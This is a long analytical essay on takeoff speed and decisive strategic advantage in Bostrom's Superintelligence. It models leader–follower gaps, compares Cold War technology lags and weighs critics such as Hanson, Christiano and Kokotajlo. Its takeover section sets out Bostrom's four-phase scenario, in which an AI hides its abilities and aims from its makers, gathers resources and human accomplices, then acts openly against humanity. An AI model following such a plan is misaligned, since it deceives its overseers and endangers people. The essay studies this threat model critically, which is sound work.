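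The assumption that recalcitrance falls is a weaker point. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going by steadily spending more money and hiring more people, so progress per unit of effort was slower than the overall rate. Bostrom acknowledges this in an endnote, and answers that the 18-month doubling time may be more plausible once software gains are included. But he infers the fall in recalcitrance from an assumed growth rate, without independent evidence that AI gets easier to improve as it improves.

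### A follower six months behind

Box 4 has no rival in it, but adding one is simple. Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same growth as the leader, six months later. After the crossover, the formula has the solution

I/c = x / (1 − x), where x = 2^(t/18 − 1)

and t is the number of months since the system's own crossover. At t = 0, x is one half and I/c is 1. At t = 18, x is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The table compares the two projects, with capacity at the crossover set to 1.

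| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 17.9 | 259 | 3.8 | 69 |

For a year after the crossover, the leader is never much more than twice as capable as the follower. Most of the gap opens in the last month. When the leader reaches its thousandfold gain, a couple of days after the last row of the table, it is about 260 times as capable as the follower. The gap is much smaller if the follower is only one month behind, with the leader twice as capable at month 17 and 11 times as capable at month 17.9.

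Steady exponential growth produces a different pattern. The ratio then stays the same for as long as the growth lasts, at

2^(lag / doubling time).

If capability doubles every 18 months, a project with a six-month lead is always 1.26 times as capable as its follower, but if capability doubles every month, it is always 64 times as capable. So even exponential growth can turn a short lead into a large gap if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

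In all these cases the follower stays six months behind, so unless the leader interferes, the follower will be able to do at month 23.9 whatever the leader could do at month 17.9. The ratio of their capacities also depends on how far the curve continues. If a practical limit stops both systems at 25 times their crossover capacity, the ratio peaks at about 8 in month 17, and by month 23 the two systems are equal.

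### How much depends on the shape of the curve

If each improvement makes the next one harder, the leader's relative advantage can shrink. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers the case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The system's growing effort and the growing resistance then cancel out, so it improves at a constant rate. A leader on this path stays ahead of a follower by the same amount, so the ratio between their intelligence levels falls towards 1 as both improve. If recalcitrance rises more slowly, growth accelerates but remains slower than exponential, and the ratio still shrinks. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio's suspicion that growing complexity could stop AI as if by a wall, which in these terms means that recalcitrance could rise steeply.

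The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out an economic version of the condition for divergence. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let the AI workforce be the available computing power multiplied by A. Economists often assume that output rises as the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. They also assume that ideas get harder to find as A rises, at a rate given by β. With computing power held fixed, growth is then proportional to

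A^(1 + λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and A goes to infinity in finite time. If λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential. Well after the crossover, growth in Box 4 is close to I², which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. This means that extra workers never get in the way and ideas never get harder to find, which is about the most favourable case these economic assumptions allow. If λ is 0.3, as Greenblatt and Lifland guessed for very large research teams, the explosion happens only if β is below 0.3.

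Ord also found a narrow class of growth between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. A leader on such a curve would still pull away from its follower without limit.

A more practical obstacle is that AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and test each new version before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite by any particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which an AI designs faster computers for itself to run on. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on,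 so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation time has a lower limit, however short, only a finite number of doublings can fit into those four years.

A large gap can still open if the system in Box 4 can use its improved abilities only once every three months, when it finishes a new version. At month 18, where the original formula diverges, the system is about 11 times as capable as it was at the crossover. It is 42 times as capable at month 21 and nearly 6,000 times at month 24, when a follower six months behind has reached only 11 times. The 140-fold gain from the last version is hard to believe, but a fixed cycle by itself only delays the explosion.

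Ord thinks it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed and level off. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would grow during the acceleration, then hold steady at a value that depends on the machine-speed doubling time. For a six-month lag, the ratio is 64 if capability doubles every month, but only 4 if it doubles every three months. Once the leader levels off, the follower catches up. Ord concludes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the curve's shape, would compress a decade of progress into a year. A six-month lag would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

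All these ratios depend on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that ranks players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure they have improved exponentially. A ratio of 69 on one scale could be a modest difference on another, whereas the lag is the same on both. In Box 4 the scale is the ability to improve AI systems, and a 69-fold advantage in that ability need not mean an equal one in diplomacy or war.

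The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number that might grow without end. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, replied that Bostrom calls the single number a simplification and offers his equations only as illustration. The argument doesn't need the single number, since a system that programs better than people could write one that programs better still. But MIRI grants that this leaves open whether the system's other abilities would rise along with its programming or lag far behind. For Box 4, Bostrom claims only that the feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be.

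### The race between projects

The speed of the takeoff also determines what outsiders can do about it. In a slow takeoff, governments would have decades to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. In a moderate one, they would have to rely on the institutions and security systems they already had. In a fast one, Bostrom thinks people could at most carry out a simple plan prepared in advance, much as a president opens the nuclear suitcase.

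Fast takeoffs by different projects will almost certainly not overlap, slow ones probably will, and moderate ones could go either way. To judge how close together projects are likely to be, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The third column below gives his approximate lags. The last two columns use the exponential growth formula to show how far ahead the leading AI project would be if the lag were the same.

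| Technology | Leader | Lag in months | Ratio if capability doubles every 18 months | Ratio if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 | 6.6 | 287 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 | 4 | 64 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
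| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 | 10 | 1,024 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb evidently run to the Soviet two-stage bomb of 1955, since Bostrom's own table dates the first Soviet device to 1953.)

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, but they vary so widely that they support very different expectations about the gap. The sample is small and covers only races between two governments that spent heavily and spied on each other. Commercial laboratories whose employees change jobs and publish papers might be closer together. Lags have shrunk over the long run. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, while the video game *Dance Dance Revolution* took one year to spread from Japan to Europe and North America.

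Secrecy can still preserve a lead in work that needs no factories. Academic researchers discovered two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s and kept them secret.

Bostrom expects a minimum lag between projects unless they deliberately coordinate. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has bet on the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A participant in *Superintelligence 7* asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Others answered that Bostrom had written only about close monitoring, that the code might suit particular hardware, and that the rival might take time to accept that its own approach was losing.

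Any leader faces imitation, because copying ideas is easier than finding them, and a conspicuous leader may also face taxes, antitrust action or expropriation. In the same session, Paul Christiano based a rival view on this, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. Bostrom accepts that these pressures hold leaders back but doubts that they always strengthen as the lead grows. A follower that is far enough behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind another loses shelter from the wind. A dominant leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the leader is itself an AI, its parts need not have private interests, so there would be no disgruntled employee for rivals to bribe or hire away.

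A gap can also open between two projects that start level if one grows faster. If one doubles its capability every six months and the other every nine, the first will be four times as capable after three years. Grace thinks such a lead is rather like a sudden jump, since some valuable advantage presumably appeared when the faster growth began. The follower would have to find or copy that advantage to stop falling further behind.

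Bostrom's main example of a lead that widens, on page 82, is a moderate takeoff in which a system needs one year to rise from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. The leading project starts six months before the next, so the two takeoffs overlap for half a year. The leader could still dominate if reaching the crossover takes the first nine months and the rest of the takeoff only three. It would then be strongly superintelligent at month 12, three months before the follower reaches its crossover at month 15. The follower would reach strong superintelligence at month 18.

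The example works because the six-month lag is longer than the three-month final stretch. If the follower started only two months behind, it would already be past its own crossover when the leader finished, and would finish two months later. Five of the six historical lags are longer than three months, though two of those are only four months. The lag for human spaceflight is shorter. Bostrom's example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. With the six-month lag, he concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to disable its competitors. It would have six months to do this before the follower also became strongly superintelligent.

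## How a large gap is supposed to give one system control of the world

In Bostrom's example of a widening lead, the first project to finish has six months before its follower catches up. That lead would put the project in charge of the world only if its system could overcome everyone who resisted, and if either the people running the project or the system itself decided to take control.

### An advantage and its use

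Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage on page 78 as the ability to dominate the world, whereas a singleton is a world order that actually exists. A country could hold a decisive strategic advantage for years and never use it. A singleton could also form without anyone having such an advantage, if every government agreed to join a world federation.

The single agency at the top of a singleton can take many forms. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom requires it to secure its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A moral code could count if everybody adopted it and it guided their behaviour closely enough, but a government of the whole Earth would not if there were independent space colonies within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, so a singleton is not in itself a catastrophe. Bostrom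 thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. His main worry was that a bad singleton would have no outside competitors to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

For an AI's lead over humanity to help it towards domination, its copies must also act together, either for one owner or for a goal of their own. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different customers might control different copies. She thinks this is what usually happens with new technologies.

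### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom examines the step from advantage to singleton using a case that he calls only vaguely analogous. The United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949. He thinks that between those years, and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one.

The United States could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a veteran of anti-war movements, and the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Von Neumann reportedly said of bombing the Russians, "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Bostrom notes he may have been trying to impress anti-communist officials.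 Russell seems to have wanted the threat mainly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons.

The United States did propose international control in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under the Baruch plan, the United States would give up its monopoly, and an international agency would take charge of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none of them could block its own punishment for cheating. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

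Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", with more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a government muddling through with short-term objectives and poor information. This supports Bostrom's view that confusion restrains human powers. But it makes the American case a poor test of what a power does with a decisive advantage, because Washington never made a clear choice about what to do with the monopoly.

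It is also doubtful that the advantage was decisive. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that it had a good air force and air defences in 1945, so losing a few cities might have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. If the second participant is right, the United States had no decisive advantage to refrain from using.

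A commenter in *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, guesses that the United States held back because killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable when nobody could call it self-defence. On this view, what counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the values of whoever holds it, because a government that will not kill millions has no usable advantage if it can only win by killing them.

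The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months without producing a singleton, so a long lead in one strategically important weapon need not lead to world control. This is weaker evidence about a lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate against a first strike, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. They also warn that the early nuclear years are a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

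Members of the reading group pointed out that in the 16th century, Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others in *Superintelligence 7* objected that European diseases helped the Spanish, and that many local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to keep a favoured position afterwards. Another member, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that an AI could also recruit one human faction against another. The conquests suggest that a small group can defeat a divided population, even one it could never have beaten all at once.

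### What restrains people, and might not restrain an AI

Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton, and argues that most of them could be weaker for an AI.

People usually value each additional unit of a resource less than the one before. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no state would risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. An AI might instead value every unit equally. It would then be indifferent to both bets, because they only break even on average, but it would accept the second if the chance rose to 11%. Almost any human government would still refuse.

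People also follow rules that have little to do with maximising anything. They may dislike risk for its own sake, stop when they have enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as they think a president or a general should. Bostrom says an artificial agent need not behave this way. He adds that revolutions often fail to achieve what their leaders promised, which makes people wary of drastic, untried steps. A superintelligence might predict the results of such steps more accurately, and so have less reason to hesitate.

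Conspirators also have to fear one another. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep to the existing rules. A single unified agent would not have this problem. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that it may return if a group of people controls the AI, though by then they may have new ways of making binding agreements. The problem could also affect a collective superintelligence whose members had separate interests, so this part of his argument fits a single mind or a clan of like-minded copies much better than it fits MegaEarth.

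These arguments show that an AI could lack the restraints, but not that it would. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this either, since it equally allows a superintelligence with modest goals and a strong dislike of risk. Bostrom instead relies on his separate claim that simple, open-ended goals are easier to build. A larger lead does not by itself weaken any of these restraints.

How much harm an AI would do in taking control depends on how far ahead it is. Even when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it could not have conquered the world by nuclear war without moral, economic, political and human harm that Bostrom calls almost unthinkably large. He then imagines a nation with a greater lead, which could disarm all others at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. It would be much more tempted to do so. A nation even further ahead might need no force, because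 it could persuade most people elsewhere to lay down their arms.

Different goals would remove only some of these drawbacks. An AI that did not care about human deaths would still lose power stations and chip factories that it needed, and would still risk defeat. Those drawbacks become small only when the AI is far stronger than its opponents. An advantage can therefore be decisive by the definition on page 78 and still have drawbacks too great to justify using it.

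In the Box 4 model with a follower six months behind, the leader is only 2.3 times as capable as the follower a year after its crossover, but 69 times as capable just before month 18. If those ratios applied to a conflict, which they may not, the leader would suffer heavy losses by attacking during most of that period and light losses only near the end. On pages 89 and 90, Bostrom concludes only that a power with superintelligence would be more likely than past powers to form a singleton if its strategic advantage were "sufficiently large".

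### Six superpowers

Bostrom doubts that we could judge what a superintelligence can do from familiar scores such as IQ. A future AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be extremely good at IQ tests and still lack the general intelligence of a normal adult. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills it involves | What a system could gain from it |
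|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research on better thinking | Greater intelligence of its own |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
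| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, access to space |
| Economic productivity | Many kinds of paid intellectual work | Wealth to spend on influence and hardware |

A fully developed superintelligence would have all six. Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have only some of them for long. For example, an engineering AI might have only technology research, but it might also need to understand people well to work out what its users wanted. In an endnote, he adds that the AI's superiority could depend on access to laboratory equipment where clever design cannot replace experiments.

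Bostrom defines all six superpowers relative to the abilities of others (p. 104). A system has the hacking superpower only if it is highly skilled compared with the security experts it is up against, and the same applies to strategizing against rivals and manipulating particular people. For the other three, the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 8* applies this higher standard to all six. An AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would be a commercial success, but it would fall far short of the higher standard because its income would be about one ten-thousandth of the rest of the world economy.

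So at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. If two rival AIs were equally good at hacking and far better than any person, neither would strictly have the hacking superpower. Bostrom allows in an endnote that we might sometimes say both have it, if we don't compare them with each other. But saying an AI has a superpower in the strict sense already assumes that it is ahead of its rivals, including any AIs that work for the defenders.

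### The takeover in four phases

Bostrom gives an outline of how a machine might take over the world, and warns readers not to dwell on its details. It has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that can improve its own intelligence, but they still do most of the work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and an intelligence explosion follows. It gains the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is strongly superintelligent.
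3. **Covert preparation.** It makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and aims from its makers, and gathers resources and human help.
4. **Overt implementation.** It is now strong enough to act openly. It may attack humanity, or it may ignore people and destroy their habitat with its construction projects.

Bostrom answers the objection that such a plan would have an obvious flaw by arguing that a superintelligence would not choose one that even present-day people can see must fail. It might still take a gamble with poor odds if it had nothing better. He also doubts that a lack of robots would hold it back for long, since one willing human accomplice could be enough to carry it through the covert phase. He concludes that any particular story gives only a lower limit on how quickly the system could reach its goals, because it might well find a better plan than people can.

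Bostrom's scenario assumes that the machine "has as yet no peers" (p. 95). On page 99 he repeats this condition and adds that people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Both conditions matter a great deal. In the covert phase, the system has to deceive its human programmers, but a rival AI of similar ability might notice what they miss. In the open phase, Bostrom says, the machine might also destroy any automatic systems that could offer intelligent opposition. If those included another superintelligence, either side could lose.

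Bostrom's comparison on page 93 also depends on this assumption. He suggests that a superintelligent AI may be smart compared with us in the way an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. But unlike beetles, which have no humans on their side, people might have other AIs on theirs. In a review of the book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis also questioned whether more intelligence brings a matching increase in power. He asked what would follow if a supercomputer compared with us as an elephant compares with a mouse.

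### With competitors and without

In the sixth chapter, Bostrom argues that in a world without competing agents, a superintelligence's absolute level of capability hardly matters once it is above a certain minimum, because the system can later learn to do whatever it cannot do yet (p. 99). This seems at first to make the size of the gap unimportant. He refers back to his claim that the three forms have equal indirect reach, and adds that several combinations of superpowers would be enough to acquire the rest.

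Bostrom calls the minimum the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A system is above it if it could eventually settle and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe, assuming it was patient and careful about existential risks and faced no intelligent opposition. He thinks that humanity is already well above the threshold with its present technology. If united and careful, humanity could put off dangerous inventions until it had improved its education and collective decision-making, and then settle space. He suggests that people with stone axes and fire were perhaps above the threshold 20,000 years ago, although they had no realistic chance of forming a singleton.

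An agent with ordinary human abilities could shape the distant future, given enough time, enough care and no opponents. In Bostrom's argument, superhuman intelligence is mainly useful for getting rid of the opponents, and to do that a system needs to be more capable than they are.

Bostrom therefore says that relative capability also matters when there are competing agents. Suppose a superintelligence could do everything that a thousand of today's best research institutes can do. This would be far more than it needed if nobody opposed it. But if a rival had the same abilities and a conflicting goal, the superintelligence might not be able to take control of anything the rival chose to defend. Bostrom gives this as the main reason for caring about takeoff speed.

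### From cheap speed to strategic skill

The book's fourth chapter explains how a system could improve quickly, and the sixth explains what a superintelligence could do with its abilities. But the improvements that come most easily in the fourth chapter may not be the ones required for the takeover in the sixth.

The quickest gains in the fourth chapter come from buying more hardware, which mostly makes a system faster or lets it run in more copies. But the takeover needs strategizing and social manipulation. On page 93, Bostrom accepts that a collective superintelligence made of enough human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower but lack the strategizing one. Some strategic thinking may also be among the tightly entangled problems that he thinks a loosely integrated collective can't solve. The beetle comparison also depends on a difference in quality, since a million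 very fast people would still not differ from us in the way we differ from beetles.

Bostrom allows on page 58 that a collective might solve such entangled problems by first amplifying its own intelligence. Similarly, he says on page 92 that a seed AI, apart from being easy to improve, most needs skill at improving intelligence, which is probably close to skill at mathematics, programming and computer science. It may understand little about people or politics at that stage, but if it is good enough at amplifying intelligence, it can use that skill to develop every other intellectual ability later, including political judgement and empathy.

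This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on time, because opponents can act before the system has developed a strategic mind. If there are competitors, the argument may also be circular, since the system would need the missing superpowers to get rid of them but could develop those superpowers only once they were gone.

Governments could also be competitors. Bostrom expects them to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to a takeoff. A powerful state might steal a foreign project, or destroy it if the host country could not deter an attack. The state would not need advanced AI of its own to do this, so the leading project's technical advantage over other laboratories gives it little direct protection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a proposal to make such interference a deliberate policy. Under "Mutual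 Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, states would try to detect and deter one another's attempts to develop superintelligence.

Governments might also fail to notice in time. Bostrom observes that AI research can look like ordinary software development, that breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and that officials might avoid the subject because they associate it with hype. He recalls how much effort it took to start the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical of the project even after it reached full scale. Bostrom concludes that nobody can rule out a total intelligence failure, especially if the breakthrough comes early.

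Another problem is that humans must make the strategic decisions until the system can. If a project has a vast workforce of fast AI researchers but no strategic superpower, its leaders will have to decide when to hide, whom to trust and whether to attack. The restraints that Bostrom thinks an AI might lack would still apply to them, because his arguments about unified agents and clear foresight do not cover a committee of executives or generals. Human control would not make this period safe, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by the AI.

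A defender of Bostrom can answer that a large enough lead gives the leading system both the time it needs and freedom from rivals. In his moderate example, the leader is six months ahead when it reaches strong superintelligence. If it then needs two months to develop the strategic skills it lacks, it has four months left to use them. If it needs a year, the follower will reach strong superintelligence six months before the leader finishes, unless the leader finds a way to slow it down. The lead must be longer than the time needed to acquire and use the missing skills, and a very fast takeoff makes this easier because the leader acquires them sooner.

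Some of that work might not get much faster. In *Superintelligence 7*, a member of the reading group argued that an AI would need a long time to learn how to influence people, because books are of little help. He looked up 155 heads of government in five countries and found that they first took office at an average age of 54.3. This is weak evidence, because voters' preferences and party careers also determine when politicians reach office. An AI could also practise on thousands of people at once, while a politician can attend only one meeting at a time. But practice with plans that take months is harder to speed up, because the results aren't known until the months have passed.

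The defender can also say that the leader might not need every superpower. Bostrom notes that one of the takeover plans he describes, which a human thought up, needs only human-level strategizing because the system has superior technology. An AI could perhaps win with ordinary strategy if it could design technology that its rivals could not develop a defence against before it acted. A system that led mainly in speed or numbers, however, would first have to develop that technology, including running any experiments and building any factories it required, before its rivals caught up.

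## The view that many projects would advance together

A leading system has time to develop the skills it lacks only if its rivals stay well behind. Several of Bostrom's critics doubt that any project would get that far ahead. Most accept that machines will eventually outperform people, and some expect economic growth to become extremely fast. But they expect many firms and countries to share in the progress, because each would buy, copy or rediscover most of what the others had.

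### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson has defended this view since before the book was published. In 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI, built by one small team, could quickly improve itself until it dominated the world. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools that each help improve the others. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over the world. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, since bursts of mutual improvement are common and usually run out. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that redesigns itself improves the mind doing the redesigning, whereas ordinary tools don't change the toolmaker's brain.

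Bostrom's book did not change Hanson's mind. He thinks "intelligence" is our name for being good at many mental tasks. This takes thousands of good specialised parts, so he sees no single place to improve it. In his analogy, somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured one blacksmith forging it, when it actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

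Hanson's main question is how one project could innovate faster than everybody else combined. Better software makes it easier to write still better software, but this gives the project no special advantage if it is also true for everyone else. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the sales that could pay for its growth. He allows one exception, for brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so completing one could bring a sudden gain.

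According to Grace's notes on the book, Hanson worked in AI for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most innovation is made up of many small advances, and that citations don't show academic progress arriving in unusually large lumps. Neither point is very strong evidence. Hanson left the field in the 1990s, long before one general type of neural network, the transformer, turned out to work for translation, programming and much else. Citations also can't measure a breakthrough that its discoverer keeps secret, which is the case that matters here. But Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their competitors were soon building on it. That example counts against Hanson's claim about small innovations but supports his claim that good ideas spread.

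*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will probably enter a new phase within the next few centuries and may then double every few months or faster. He disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how evenly that growth will be spread.

### Slightly weaker AI comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly less capable one that people are already using widely. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards, but the project with the best AI would face rivals, governments and security teams that had good AI of their own.

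The argument depends on slightly weaker AI systems being nearly as useful as the strongest ones. If AI were of little use until someone found a last missing insight, as Bostrom thinks possible, the defenders would have no widely used earlier system to help them.

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 report on AI services. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares the report with his own view, which is that innovations are small, whereas Drexler argues that tasks can be kept small. Separate firms could supply many specific services, each too narrow in scope to have a reason to take over the world. Learning a task and performing it would be separate services. AI could then speed up AI research across an industry without any one system improving itself. Anyone who built an ambitious, independent agent would release it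 into a world that already had strong tools for planning and defence. Drexler's model allows for agents as one class of product. It therefore shows that general intelligence does not have to come as a single agent, but not that developers will choose to keep the services apart.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, reexamined the classic arguments for a sudden jump and found them less convincing than their influence suggested. One of his arguments is that AI research consists of many different tasks, which machines will probably take over a few at a time, so the feedback from self-improvement should grow gradually rather than start all at once.

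This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's Box 4. In that example the system contributes nothing to its own improvement before the crossover, then suddenly supplies half of all the effort. If its contribution had counted from the start, growth would have sped up earlier and more smoothly, but the formula would still go to infinity. Gradual automation would give rivals more warning and more time to automate their own research, but it would not prevent the acceleration.

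### A 10,000-fold increase in productivity

In a 2014 guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or wartime coalition. A small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than everyone else together, unless its lead outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

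A member of the reading group objected that the figure was too high. A project would not need half the world economy if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and it could also steal what it did not produce. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase, from a billion dollars to 10 trillion, would leave the team with a modest share of world output, which was then nearly 80 trillion. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He said theft would work only if the project were better at it than everyone else, and he thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs.

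He conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared, but he would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked close. He also accepted that the relative value of different resources could change abruptly. If AI research capacity grew from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

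For such a revaluation to take the company from 0.01% to 90%, its assets would have to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everything else. The company would also need to own nearly all of the revalued resource. If five companies had equal shares of the world's AI research capacity, a revaluation would make all five powerful but none dominant. Christiano added that the change would have to be fast and unexpected, since investors and governments that saw it coming would buy in or intervene. He thought this was not too likely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely.

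A project may also do better by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Grace imagines a lone inventor of writing who might have seen it as a good way to think faster and seize power, but should probably have shared it. She doubts that AI projects will face a difficult choice between the two, because one will probably be obviously better in the circumstances.

### A lead measured in ideas and a lead measured in years

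In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's gradual picture for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project could still dominate. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that in the industrial era a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. No country ever got that far ahead. But if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of change will take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

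He also answered Hanson's question about out-innovating the world. Suppose every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than one company does. He expected leaks to become only slightly more frequent than they are now, because they depend on human employees and institutions. He also expected investors to support an unprofitable laboratory for years, as DeepMind's parent company had done. He put the chance that some project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more. (In his story the lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. By his own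 multipliers it would be 5 to 50.)

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the follower lacks, which gives the leader a three-year lead. If everyone then finds ideas ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. The lead required for domination has shrunk from 30 years to three, but the leader's actual lead has shrunk by the same factor, so the acceleration has not helped it.

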